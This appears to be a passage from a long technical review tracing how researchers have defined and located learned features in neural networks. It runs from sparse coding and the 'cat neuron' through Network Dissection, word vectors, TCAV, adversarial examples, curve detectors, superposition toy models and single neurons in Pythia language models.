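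Simple cells, in the first visual area of the mammalian brain, also respond to edges at a particular place, orientation and scale. The learned elements matched these cells only approximately. For example, the elements were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells. But earlier learning algorithms had not produced a full set of elements with all three properties, and Olshausen and Field produced one by requiring only that their algorithm keep the information and use few elements. Barez and colleagues trace today's sparse autoencoders directly to this line of work, with a network's activations in place of the image patches.

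### Faces and cats without labels

A face detector is much more complex than an edge detector. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), a team from Google and Stanford tried to learn one by using a larger network and more data. The network had nine layers and a billion adjustable weights. Its objective again combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, this time on small groups of units. The team trained it without labels for three days on 1,000 machines, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos.

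They then looked for a neuron that could tell faces from other images. On a test set of 37,000 images, the best one was right 81.7% of the time. Always answering "no face" would score 64.8%, the best neuron in the same network before training scored 67%, and the best of 100,000 simple templates scored 74%. The best neurons for cat faces and human bodies reached about 75% and 77%. When the team removed images with detectable faces from the training data and retrained the network, the best face neuron's accuracy dropped to 72.5%, so the ability came from seeing faces.

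The work became famous for finding a cat neuron in a network trained on unlabelled video. Le and colleagues did use labelled images to find the neuron, though. They tested every neuron at 20 thresholds and reported the one that performed best, so people still chose both the concept and the neuron to match it. The name "the cat neuron" also overstates how well it detected cats, since its accuracy was 75% and a constant answer would get 65%. As further evidence that the face neuron detected faces, they computed the input that would activate it most strongly, and it looked like a face.

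Le and colleagues also used the learned features to classify images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After further training with labels, the network chose the correct category out of about 22,000 for 15.8% of images. The best earlier result was 9.3%, and random guessing would score less than 0.005%. However, the same network reached 13.6% without any unsupervised training, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from training a large network on labelled pixels. On a smaller version with about 10,000 categories, the network beat the earlier record of 16.7% only when it was first trained on unlabelled data, scoring 19.2% with that training and 16.1% without it.

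### AlexNet and off-the-shelf features

The next advance came from training on labelled images. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in an image. It has 60 million weights and 650,000 neurons in eight layers. They trained it to sort 1.2 million labelled photographs into 1,000 classes. On the test images from the 2010 ImageNet contest, its top five guesses missed the right class 17.0% of the time. The best published result until then was 25.7%, from a system built on hand-designed SIFT features. In the 2012 contest, a variant of AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which also relied on hand-designed features.

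Contest entries had been improving by adjusting features of that kind, and a gap of almost eleven points was hard to dismiss. AlexNet's designers chose the number of layers and the size of the detectors, but training determined what the detectors responded to. According to Barez and colleagues, later visualisations by Zeiler and Fergus showed edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. Sparse coding had also found edges, although its goal was quite different.

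Networks trained to name 1,000 kinds of object learned features that were also useful for other tasks. Jeff Donahue and colleagues tested this in 2013 with DeCAF, a system that ran images through a network of AlexNet's design and kept the activations of a late layer. Ali Sharif Razavian and colleagues did much the same with another ImageNet network in *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014). Both groups trained only a linear classifier on these activations, for tasks such as recognising scenes or telling bird species apart, and on most of them they matched or beat systems that specialists had built for them.

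The classifier still had the form w·φ(x), as Samuel's checkers program did, but φ was now the lower part of a trained network. "CNN features" came to mean the entire list of activations in a layer, typically 4,096 numbers. Researchers judged these features by their usefulness, as designers had always judged theirs. They usually could not say what any one number stood for, but they could use the features without knowing.

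### Hopes for a good representation

In their 2013 review *Representation Learning*, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent defined a good representation, or set of learned features, as one that makes it easier to extract useful information when building a classifier or other predictor. Since no one can know in advance what information a future task will need, they recommended separating as many of the underlying causes of the data as possible while discarding little information. For photographs of faces, those causes might include the person's identity, the pose and the lighting.

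Researchers called a representation "disentangled" if a change in one underlying factor changed only one entry. Hinton's family-tree network came close to this with nationality, but its code for each person left out sex, because the task made it redundant. A disentangled representation was supposed to be independent of any task, so researchers hoped to learn it from unlabelled data.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot provide it. Their argument works in a small example. Suppose every image shows a single dot. One program makes the images by drawing a horizontal position x and a vertical position y, independently, from the same bell curve centred on zero. A second program draws two numbers u and v from that same curve and uses them as positions along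 the two diagonals:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2.

A round, bell-shaped cloud of dots looks the same after rotation, so the two programs produce the same images equally often. A learner trained only on images therefore cannot determine which program made them, however many it is given. But u and v each depend on both x and y. Moving the dot one unit to the right changes x by 1 and does not change y, while u and v both change by about 0.71. A representation with one entry for x and one for y is therefore disentangled if the first program made the images and entangled if the second did.

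The example uses a bell curve for simplicity, but the same problem arises for any independent factors with smooth distributions. One can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching. There are infinitely many rotations, and each gives another set of factors that fits the data perfectly. There is no more reason to choose one set than another, just as there was no more reason to describe Watanabe's birds starting from "yellow" than from "drab".

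The proof applies to arbitrary data and to methods with no preference among solutions that fit equally well. Such a preference, like Olshausen and Field's penalty, is called an inductive bias. A follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), notes that real data may have structure the theorem ignores, so a method could find the true factors in practice. That would require the method's bias to match the data, and nobody can confirm the match from the unlabelled data.

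Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether the six leading methods had the right biases. All were variants of an autoencoder that compresses each image into ten numbers and rebuilds the image from them, with a training penalty that encourages the ten numbers to be independent. The researchers trained each method on seven sets of images, using six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points for each set, which produced 12,600 models. The images were simple and the researchers knew the true factors behind them, so they could score how well each model had separated those factors.

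The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. Runs with a bad setting often beat runs with a good one because they had a luckier starting point. Researchers could not have identified the lucky runs without knowing the true factors, because measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably track the scores. Settings that had done well on one set of images and one score did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time when retried on the same images and score with a new starting point. With different images and a different score, the figure fell to 54.9%, close to chance.

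They also found no reliable evidence that more disentangled models let a classifier learn from fewer examples, which is one of the main reasons for wanting such models. They urged caution about this result, because models that seldom disentangle anything are a poor test of the benefits of disentangling. For future work, they suggested giving the learner slightly more information than separate images provide, such as the order of frames in a video or the knowledge that certain images belong together.

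## Single neurons or directions, 2013 to 2021

In this section, "feature" again means a learned feature, and the question is where in a network to look for one. In a layer with 256 neurons, the obvious places to look are the 256 neurons. But any direction in the layer's activation space assigns a number to each input, and a neuron is just the direction along one axis. If the axes have no special role, describing a network neuron by neuron is as arbitrary as describing Watanabe's birds with "yellow" rather than "drab".

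### Random directions and rotated layers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether single neurons are more meaningful than random directions. They compared the images that most activated a given neuron with the images that had the largest φ(x)·v, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector and v is a random direction. In a network that read handwritten digits, one neuron's top images shared a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction's shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for random directions were as coherent as those for neurons. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

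Their evidence was a few rows of pictures, which they judged by eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. A unit in a convolutional network has an activation at every position in an image, so it produces a map. For each unit, Bau and colleagues kept the positions with the top 0.5% of its activations and compared that region with the region people had labelled, using a ratio called intersection over union:

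IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region),

with both counts summed over the dataset. They called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04, and scored a layer by the number of different concepts its units detected.

The threshold is low. If the unit's region and the labelled region each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since 8/192 is about 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the counts but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people to check the labels for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. Among units that people found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written labels.

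For the main test, they randomly rotated the activation vectors of that layer's 256 units, in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places such as kitchens, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts detected fell gradually as the rotation increased, and a full rotation reduced it by 80%. If random directions were as interpretable as neurons, the number should have stayed about the same.

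The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, confirmed this by retraining the later layers of a network on rotated activations. The retrained network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation.

### How far the two results conflict

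Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the most extreme images, which can make a direction that responds to several things look as if it responds to one. Suppose one neuron's activation runs from 0 to 10 depending on how clearly a photograph shows a dog, another neuron does the same for wheels, and no photograph shows both. The direction (0.8, 0.6) then gives dog photographs values up to 8 and wheel photographs values up to 6. Every photograph above 6 shows a dog, so somebody who sees only the top images would call this a dog direction, even though the photographs below 6 include wheels as well as dogs.

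In a real case from Zhou and colleagues, after rotation, the images that most activated the best direction for detecting heads looked highly consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that activate parts of a network, reports from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do, which is consistent with both results.

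Szegedy and colleagues were therefore wrong to conclude that neurons are no better than random directions, though their observation still holds. *Network Dissection* leaves open whether neurons are the best directions, because a random rotation produces 256 directions without searching for good ones. Bau and colleagues note that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units. Their score also misses any unit that detects something not on their list of 1,197 concepts.

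The advantage of neurons also depends on how a network is trained. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, accuracy hardly changed but the number of detectors dropped considerably. Olah (2022) suggests in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that neurons have this advantage because functions such as ReLU often encourage features to line up with them. By this reasoning, a representation without such a function should have no favoured axes.

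### Word vectors

Word vectors are a representation of this kind. A program learns one vector for each word, for example by predicting which words appear near each other. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that if you take the vector for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", the closest word vector is the one for "queen".

Invented vectors with two dimensions show how this can happen. Let "man" be (1, 1), "woman" (1, 4), "king" (6, 2) and "queen" (6, 5). Then

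king − man + woman = (6, 2) − (1, 1) + (1, 4) = (6, 5).

The sum works because the step from "man" to "woman", (0, 3), is the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The direction of that step represents gender. In real vectors the match is only approximate. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris". The step from a country to its capital therefore also has a roughly constant direction.

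In the invented example, gender happens to be the second coordinate. Training doesn't favour this outcome, because the predictions depend on dot products between vectors, which don't change when all the vectors rotate together. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that single coordinates of word vectors are therefore unlikely to carry meaning. The argument for directions is stronger for word vectors than for AlexNet, where rotation made the coordinates harder to interpret.

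A word with several meanings has only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had:

tie ≈ α₁ × tie (clothing) + α₂ × tie (drawn match) + …

They proved, under a simplified model of how text is produced, that each weight is the share of the word's uses with that sense. If 70% of the uses of "tie" mean clothing and 30% mean a drawn match, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. They tested this by replacing random pairs of words with a single made-up word and comparing its learned vector with the predicted one. For GloVe, a standard type of word vector, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) was 0.91 with ten such pairs and 0.77 with 30,000.

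The harder problem is recovering the senses from the sum, since a vector can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues solved it by assuming that words share parts, so the clothing sense of "tie" should use the same direction as "shoe" and "jacket". They looked for one set of directions that could rebuild every word's vector with only a few directions per word. This is Olshausen and Field's sparse coding applied to word vectors instead of image patches. Arora and colleagues set the number of directions at about 2,000 and called them atoms of discourse. One can interpret each atom by listing the words nearest to it. The method used neither neurons nor hand-labelled senses.

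### Directions for chosen concepts

Another way to find a direction is to start from a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a concept matters to a trained network's decisions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" matters to a network that recognises doctors.

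The user collects some images that show women and some that do not, and runs both sets through the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activation vectors. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the women, is the concept vector v. The next step is to take photographs of doctors and calculate how fast the network's "doctor" output h changes as the activation vector a moves along v:

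sensitivity = ∇h(a)·v.

The TCAV score is the share of these photographs for which the sensitivity is positive. A high score means moving the activations towards "woman" usually raises the "doctor" output.

This calculation would rule out the direction (1, −1) from the first section. That direction separated the two emails, but the toy network's score has zero sensitivity to it for every email.

TCAV tests only concepts that someone has thought to collect examples of. Its users must think of the concepts themselves, as Samuel did with the terms for his checkers program. But the network has already learned its features, and it may use many that the users haven't thought of.

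### Features that people cannot see

Szegedy and colleagues had already found evidence that networks respond to things people miss. Their 2013 paper also reported adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. The researchers altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet classified every one as an ostrich. Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled many others, including networks trained on different data, so the effect was not limited to a single training run.

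Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation based on a formal definition. A feature is any function f that takes an input and returns a number. For convenience, they rescale it to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

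It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the worst change δ from a set of small permitted changes:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Suppose half the photographs show dogs (+1) and half show cats (−1). The shape of the ears, scored +1 or −1, matches the label 90% of the time, so its usefulness, or correlation with the label, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A faint pattern in the pixels matches 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Tiny changes to the pixels do not affect the ears, but they can make the pattern match the wrong label in every photograph, so its worst-case correlation is −1. The pattern is useful but not robust. Ordinary training still favours it because it predicts the label better than the ears do.

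To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on normal images with correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In another, they changed the labels systematically, for example by labeling all dogs as cats. If a network learned from the systematic version to recognize dogs by how they look to people, it would label normal photographs of dogs as cats. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

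| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, systematic new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks had learned something from mislabelled dog images that helped them recognise real cats, and a person looking at the training images could not have identified it.

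One objection is that the alterations might also have slightly changed robust features. Gabriel Goh found that this could account for a small amount of accuracy in the version with random labels, but it can't explain the accuracy in the systematic version, where robust features point to the wrong answer. Some adversarial examples also have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not exploit useful features at all, and networks could not learn to classify normal images from them.

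This experiment showed that a network's features can be real, in the sense that they predict the correct label on new images, without being recognisable to people. Until then, it was natural to treat "feature" and "something a person would recognise" as nearly the same thing. *Network Dissection* and TCAV both start from human concepts, so neither can show that the concepts it finds are most of what a network uses. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

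Their definition also counts any function of the input as a feature, including a mixture of features. Olah objects that this treats a detector for cars and an arbitrary detector for "cars and cats" as equally good features, when only the car detector seems to correspond to something important in the world.

### "Zoom In" and the curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Zoom In* that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." They added that features correspond to directions, that weights connect them into "circuits", and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their glossary defines a feature almost as Ilyas and colleagues do, as a function that turns the input into a single number, but *Zoom In* also claims that the features in a network are typically "meaningful", meaning that they respond to a property one can put into words.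 They called their claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

Their best evidence came from neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seemed to detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of these neurons in one early layer, each of which responds most strongly to curves at a different angle. They generated images to activate the neurons as strongly as possible, and the images always showed curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron for the next angle rose. Simple drawings of curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs.

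They also checked what one neuron does across its whole range of activations, which the 2013 study of top images had not done. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated the neuron. Strong activations nearly always came from curves. Weak activations are far more common, and many of the images that produced them had no curve that he could see. Weighted by activation strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the images. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and for some images they could show a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. Still, 55% is a weaker result than the name "curve detector" suggests.

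The network's weights provide a different kind of evidence. Each curve detector has strong positive connections from simpler curve detectors at points along the curve it detects, and negative connections from those that respond to the opposite orientation. Neurons in later layers use the curve detectors to build circles and spirals. In the follow-up *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team set the weights of a small network by hand according to this description, and its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did. Researchers could now explain how the network computes the feature and what it uses the feature for, whereas *Network Dissection* had shown only that a unit's activations match a concept.

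Some features in InceptionV1 were unexpected. For example, some neurons respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Olah and colleagues found these neurons confusing at first but simple in retrospect. Recognisable features can also be fragile. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a curve detector's activation by several standard deviations.

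The curve detectors are strong evidence that some neurons represent features, but much weaker evidence for the general claim that features correspond to directions, because a neuron is already a direction and each of these could be understood on its own. Cammarata and colleagues spent months studying ten neurons in an early layer, and evidence from such a small part of a network can't show that features are the fundamental unit of the whole network.

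Olah and colleagues included directions in their claim because many neurons do not have a single meaning. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already found neurons in the late layers of an image classifier that responded to a mixture of things, including one whose preferred image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub. *Zoom In* calls such neurons polysemantic and gives the example of one that responds to both cats and cars. These neurons make circuits hard to read because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections between features. Olah and colleagues suspected that superposition was the cause and hoped that researchers could "unfold" polysemantic neurons into pure features.

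## Superposition and the three working definitions of 2022

Olah and colleagues suspected in 2020 that neurons respond to unrelated things because networks represent more features than they have neurons. They could not check this by counting, because nobody had a complete list of any real network's features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem by using made-up features. In its experiments, each feature is one entry in a list of random numbers, and the paper studies how a small network stores the list. The paper also discusses features of real networks, meaning properties of the input that a network represents, and offers three working definitions of them without settling on one.

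### Twenty features in five dimensions

The input to the toy network is a vector x of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues think of x as the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. The toy network compresses x into a vector h of only m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

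h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The weight table W has one column, Wᵢ, for each feature, so h is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, and Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. To read that feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and applies ReLU. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the first sum runs over the inputs and the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. The features are sparse because many real ones seem to be. Most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head, for example, and most words don't refer to Martin Luther King.

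One set of runs used 20 features and five dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, so the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. When every feature was always active, the network represented only the five most important ones, each in its own dimension. Without the ReLU, it did this at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, as the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions in pairs, with one feature's direction the exact negative of the other's. At high sparsity, the network represented many more than five features, and all of them shared dimensions. Runs with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

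A model that represents five features in two dimensions is small enough to draw. When the features are dense, the model represents only two of them. At 80% sparsity it represents four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represents all five, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of about 0.31. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are 0, then before the bias and ReLU are applied, the model's output is about 0.31 for each of the two neighbouring features and −0.81 for each of the other two. These unwanted nonzero values are called interference. ReLU removes the negative ones, and a negative bias reduces the positive ones.

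### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two equally important features share a single dimension, with weights +1 and −1 and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). For the features (0.8, 0), h is 0.8 and the outputs are (0.8, 0). For (0, 0.5), h is −0.5 and the outputs are (0, 0.5). The outputs match the features in both cases, and the network makes an error only when both features are active. For (0.8, 0.5), h is 0.3 and the outputs are (0.3, 0), so each output is too low by 0.5, the smaller of the two values.

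Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and is then uniform between 0 and 1. Both are active with probability p². The squared error is then twice the square of the smaller value, which averages 1/6 for two such numbers. The expected loss is therefore

p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the mean of the other, which is p/2. The loss is then the variance of the feature that the network dropped:

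p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing has the lower loss when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 for sharing and 0.031 for dropping a feature. At p = 0.9, it is 0.27 for sharing and about 0.10 for dropping. Sharing causes errors only when both features are active at once, which seldom happens when features are rare.

All of the gain depends on the ReLU, because the best linear network with one dimension loses p/3 − p²/4, the same as a network that drops a feature. A ReLU also matters when reading the features from outside the network. In a version with yes/no features, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the best linear readout of h recovers half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it when they are rare. A poor score on a linear test therefore doesn't show that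 a feature is missing.

In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the bias-free case exactly and found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had not expected. When both features are important and often active, both weights can be about 0.71, so h is proportional to the sum of the features and each output is their average. (With equal importance, the loss is again p/3 − p²/4.) Similarly, when two features always occur together and the network has room for only one, it represents their sum but not their difference. In both cases, the network has a direction for a mixture of the two features the researchers put in, but not for either feature alone.

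### Dropped, shared or separate

Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by varying the sparsity of two features and the importance of one of them. The network could drop an extra feature, have it share a dimension or give it its own, and it mostly switched abruptly between these outcomes. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions over a wide range of sparsity, so each took up half a dimension. Features also took up 2/3 or 2/5 of a dimension when they formed triangles or pentagons.

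Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly specific to their toy network. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, but the Redwood group found that the boundaries between outcomes differ considerably with other activation functions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studied a different toy model, in which many features also get either a full dimension or none. According to Shi and colleagues, sharing dimensions helps in that model only when the features' values have heavier tails than a bell curve, as those of sparse features can.

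Another toy network has neurons because its hidden layer has its own ReLU. It was trained to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. The obvious method needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were frequent, each neuron responded to one feature. When they were very sparse, all the neurons became polysemantic. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly contain its main feature, so it looks monosemantic to anyone who checks only those inputs.

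This result suggests that networks can compute with shared neurons as well as store information in them, but later attempts to show the same for other functions were less straightforward. In one case recounted by Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU to 100 features, and the network beat one that handles 50 features perfectly and drops the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the task also mixed the features together slightly, and that the advantage vanished without the mixing. Without mixing, training with squared error produced a network that handled half the features and dropped the others. Training with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, produced real sharing, with each feature using five to seven neurons. Whether training leads to sharing therefore depends on the loss as well as on sparsity.

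### The linear representation hypothesis

The toy network stores features as directions because its designers built it that way. Elhage and colleagues argue that real networks mostly do the same, and they call this the linear representation hypothesis. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Only the last step is linear: the activation vector is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. (The paper leaves features with several dimensions to an appendix.)

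One argument for the hypothesis is that a neuron comparing its input with a template naturally produces a larger number for a better match. Another is that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature with a single dot product if the feature has a direction. Directions may also help a network generalise, as in Hinton's example of the apes and the onions.

A network could also store information in other ways. For example, it could combine two numbers between 0 and 1 by keeping the first decimal digit of one and writing the other's digits after it, so that 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks do this often, because it is hard to learn and later layers would have to unpack the numbers before using them. They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, so the hypothesis can't be tested until someone specifies the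 features.

The paper arranges the properties that a representation might have in order of strictness:

- **Decomposable:** the activations break down into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features.
- **Linear:** each feature has a direction.
- **Without superposition:** WᵀW, the table of dot products between the feature directions, is invertible. This is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.
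- **Basis-aligned:** each feature's direction lies along the axis of a single neuron.

Elhage and colleagues expected decomposability and linearity to be widespread, and freedom from superposition and basis alignment to hold only sometimes. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) from the email example are decomposable, linear and free of superposition, but not basis-aligned. The weights +1 and −1 in one dimension are only decomposable and linear.

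The invertibility test works only if one excludes the features the network ignores. With weights 1 and 0, for example, the second feature is absent, but WᵀW is still not invertible. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that avoids this problem by requiring both that the directions overlap and that some readout can recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

### Three working definitions

None of this explains what makes something a feature. Elhage and colleagues wanted a word for properties, such as curves and gender, that researchers had seen neurons and word-vector directions respond to. They considered three definitions.

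One definition counts **any function of the input** as a feature. Ilyas and colleagues had used it in 2019. Olah objected that it includes mixtures such as "cat plus car". It also doesn't account for why some properties, such as curves, recur across networks.

One working definition counts **any property that people can understand** as a feature. All the examples that prompted the discussion fit this definition, but it would exclude any property that a network uses but people do not yet understand. If AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, relied on an important chemical structure unknown to chemists, that structure would not count as a feature until they understood it.

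One working definition is that a feature is **any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron**. Curve detectors qualify, since they appear in many sufficiently sophisticated vision models. A property that researchers have seen only in polysemantic neurons would also qualify if a larger network gave it its own neuron. Humans need not understand the property, and "cat plus car" presumably would not qualify.

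Elhage and colleagues wrote the paper with the large-network definition in mind, but said they were not "overly attached to it" and thought it important not to commit to a definition too early. They cited a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how definitions change during research.

### Is the large-network definition circular?

They also called this definition slightly circular, because applying it requires knowing when a neuron is dedicated to a single property. A neuron that responds to cats and cars is not supposed to count, but it would if "cat or car" were a single property. Watanabe's birds raised the same problem, since "grey or asleep" is a single property in a language that has the word "drab" for it. Ruling out "cat or car" seems to require a list of genuine features, which the definition was meant to supply.

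The definition can avoid circularity because it also makes a prediction about network size. Suppose neurons that respond to either cats or cars disappear as networks grow, and every network above a certain size has one neuron for cats and another for cars. Someone could then start with all functions of the input, without assuming which were natural, and pick out "cat" and "car" by seeing which neurons remain in larger networks. The definition therefore has content, but it depends on networks behaving this way.

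The evidence is mixed on whether making a network larger is enough to give each feature its own neuron. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), toy networks with more neurons had more monosemantic ones, and a large fraction became monosemantic even before there were enough neurons for every feature. But *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are more than enough neurons. The random starting weights sometimes assign two features to one neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap.

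A feature can also split as models get larger. A small language model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in computer code and for shouting. "In capitals" would then meet the definition at the smaller size but not at the larger one, and the definition doesn't set a size at which to stop.

The most serious practical problem, which Elhage and colleagues point out, is that even an arbitrarily large network may keep many of its features in superposition. Any particular feature should eventually get a neuron as networks grow, if features differ in importance. Finding a neuron for a property can therefore confirm that it is a feature, but failing to find one never rules it out, because a larger network might have one. The definition works for curve detectors, which people had already found, but gives little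 help with the much more common features known only from superposition.

### What invented features can show

The toy experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but they do not find features in any real model. The researchers chose the features, made them sparse, and used a loss that rewarded the network for reconstructing those same values. This setup let them say with certainty that a toy neuron was polysemantic, but it also means the result does not automatically carry over to a language model.

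Elhage and colleagues supported the link to real networks with observations that fit their toy results. For instance, later layers of InceptionV1 have more polysemantic neurons and plausibly detect rarer things. They also argued that language models store information about more people than they have neurons. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a network doesn't need one feature per person. Four features for shape and four for colour can describe sixteen kinds of coloured shape, and a person could similarly be represented as a combination of features such as nationality and profession.

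### "Social security" in a language model

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used the human-centred definition of a feature, a property of the input that most people would recognise. For each of more than 100 such features, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect the feature from the model's activations. The probes could use only a few neurons, and sometimes only one, so a successful probe showed which neurons to examine.

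Some of the features were compound words such as "social security", which the models receive as two tokens. In one layer, three neurons each activated on "social security" but mostly not on "social" or "security" in other phrases. Each also activated on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" from every other combination in the data almost perfectly. To illustrate with invented numbers, "social security" might activate each neuron at 2, for a total of 6, while an unrelated phrase activates one at 4 and the others at 0, for a total of 4.

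Compound words suit superposition because only one can end at any given token, so two never occur together and interfere. Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence in the weights. In theory, neurons that represent features in superposition should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, and this combination appeared mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

They also found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that seemed to respond to only one kind of input, such as French text. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly changed its loss on other text. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, the rise was only 0.2%. Even these neurons may have other, very rare triggers. A short inspection can be misleading. In a large body of text, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of one neuron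 in the smallest model came from German words beginning "Schönhe", but the neuron also responded to many different unrelated phrases.

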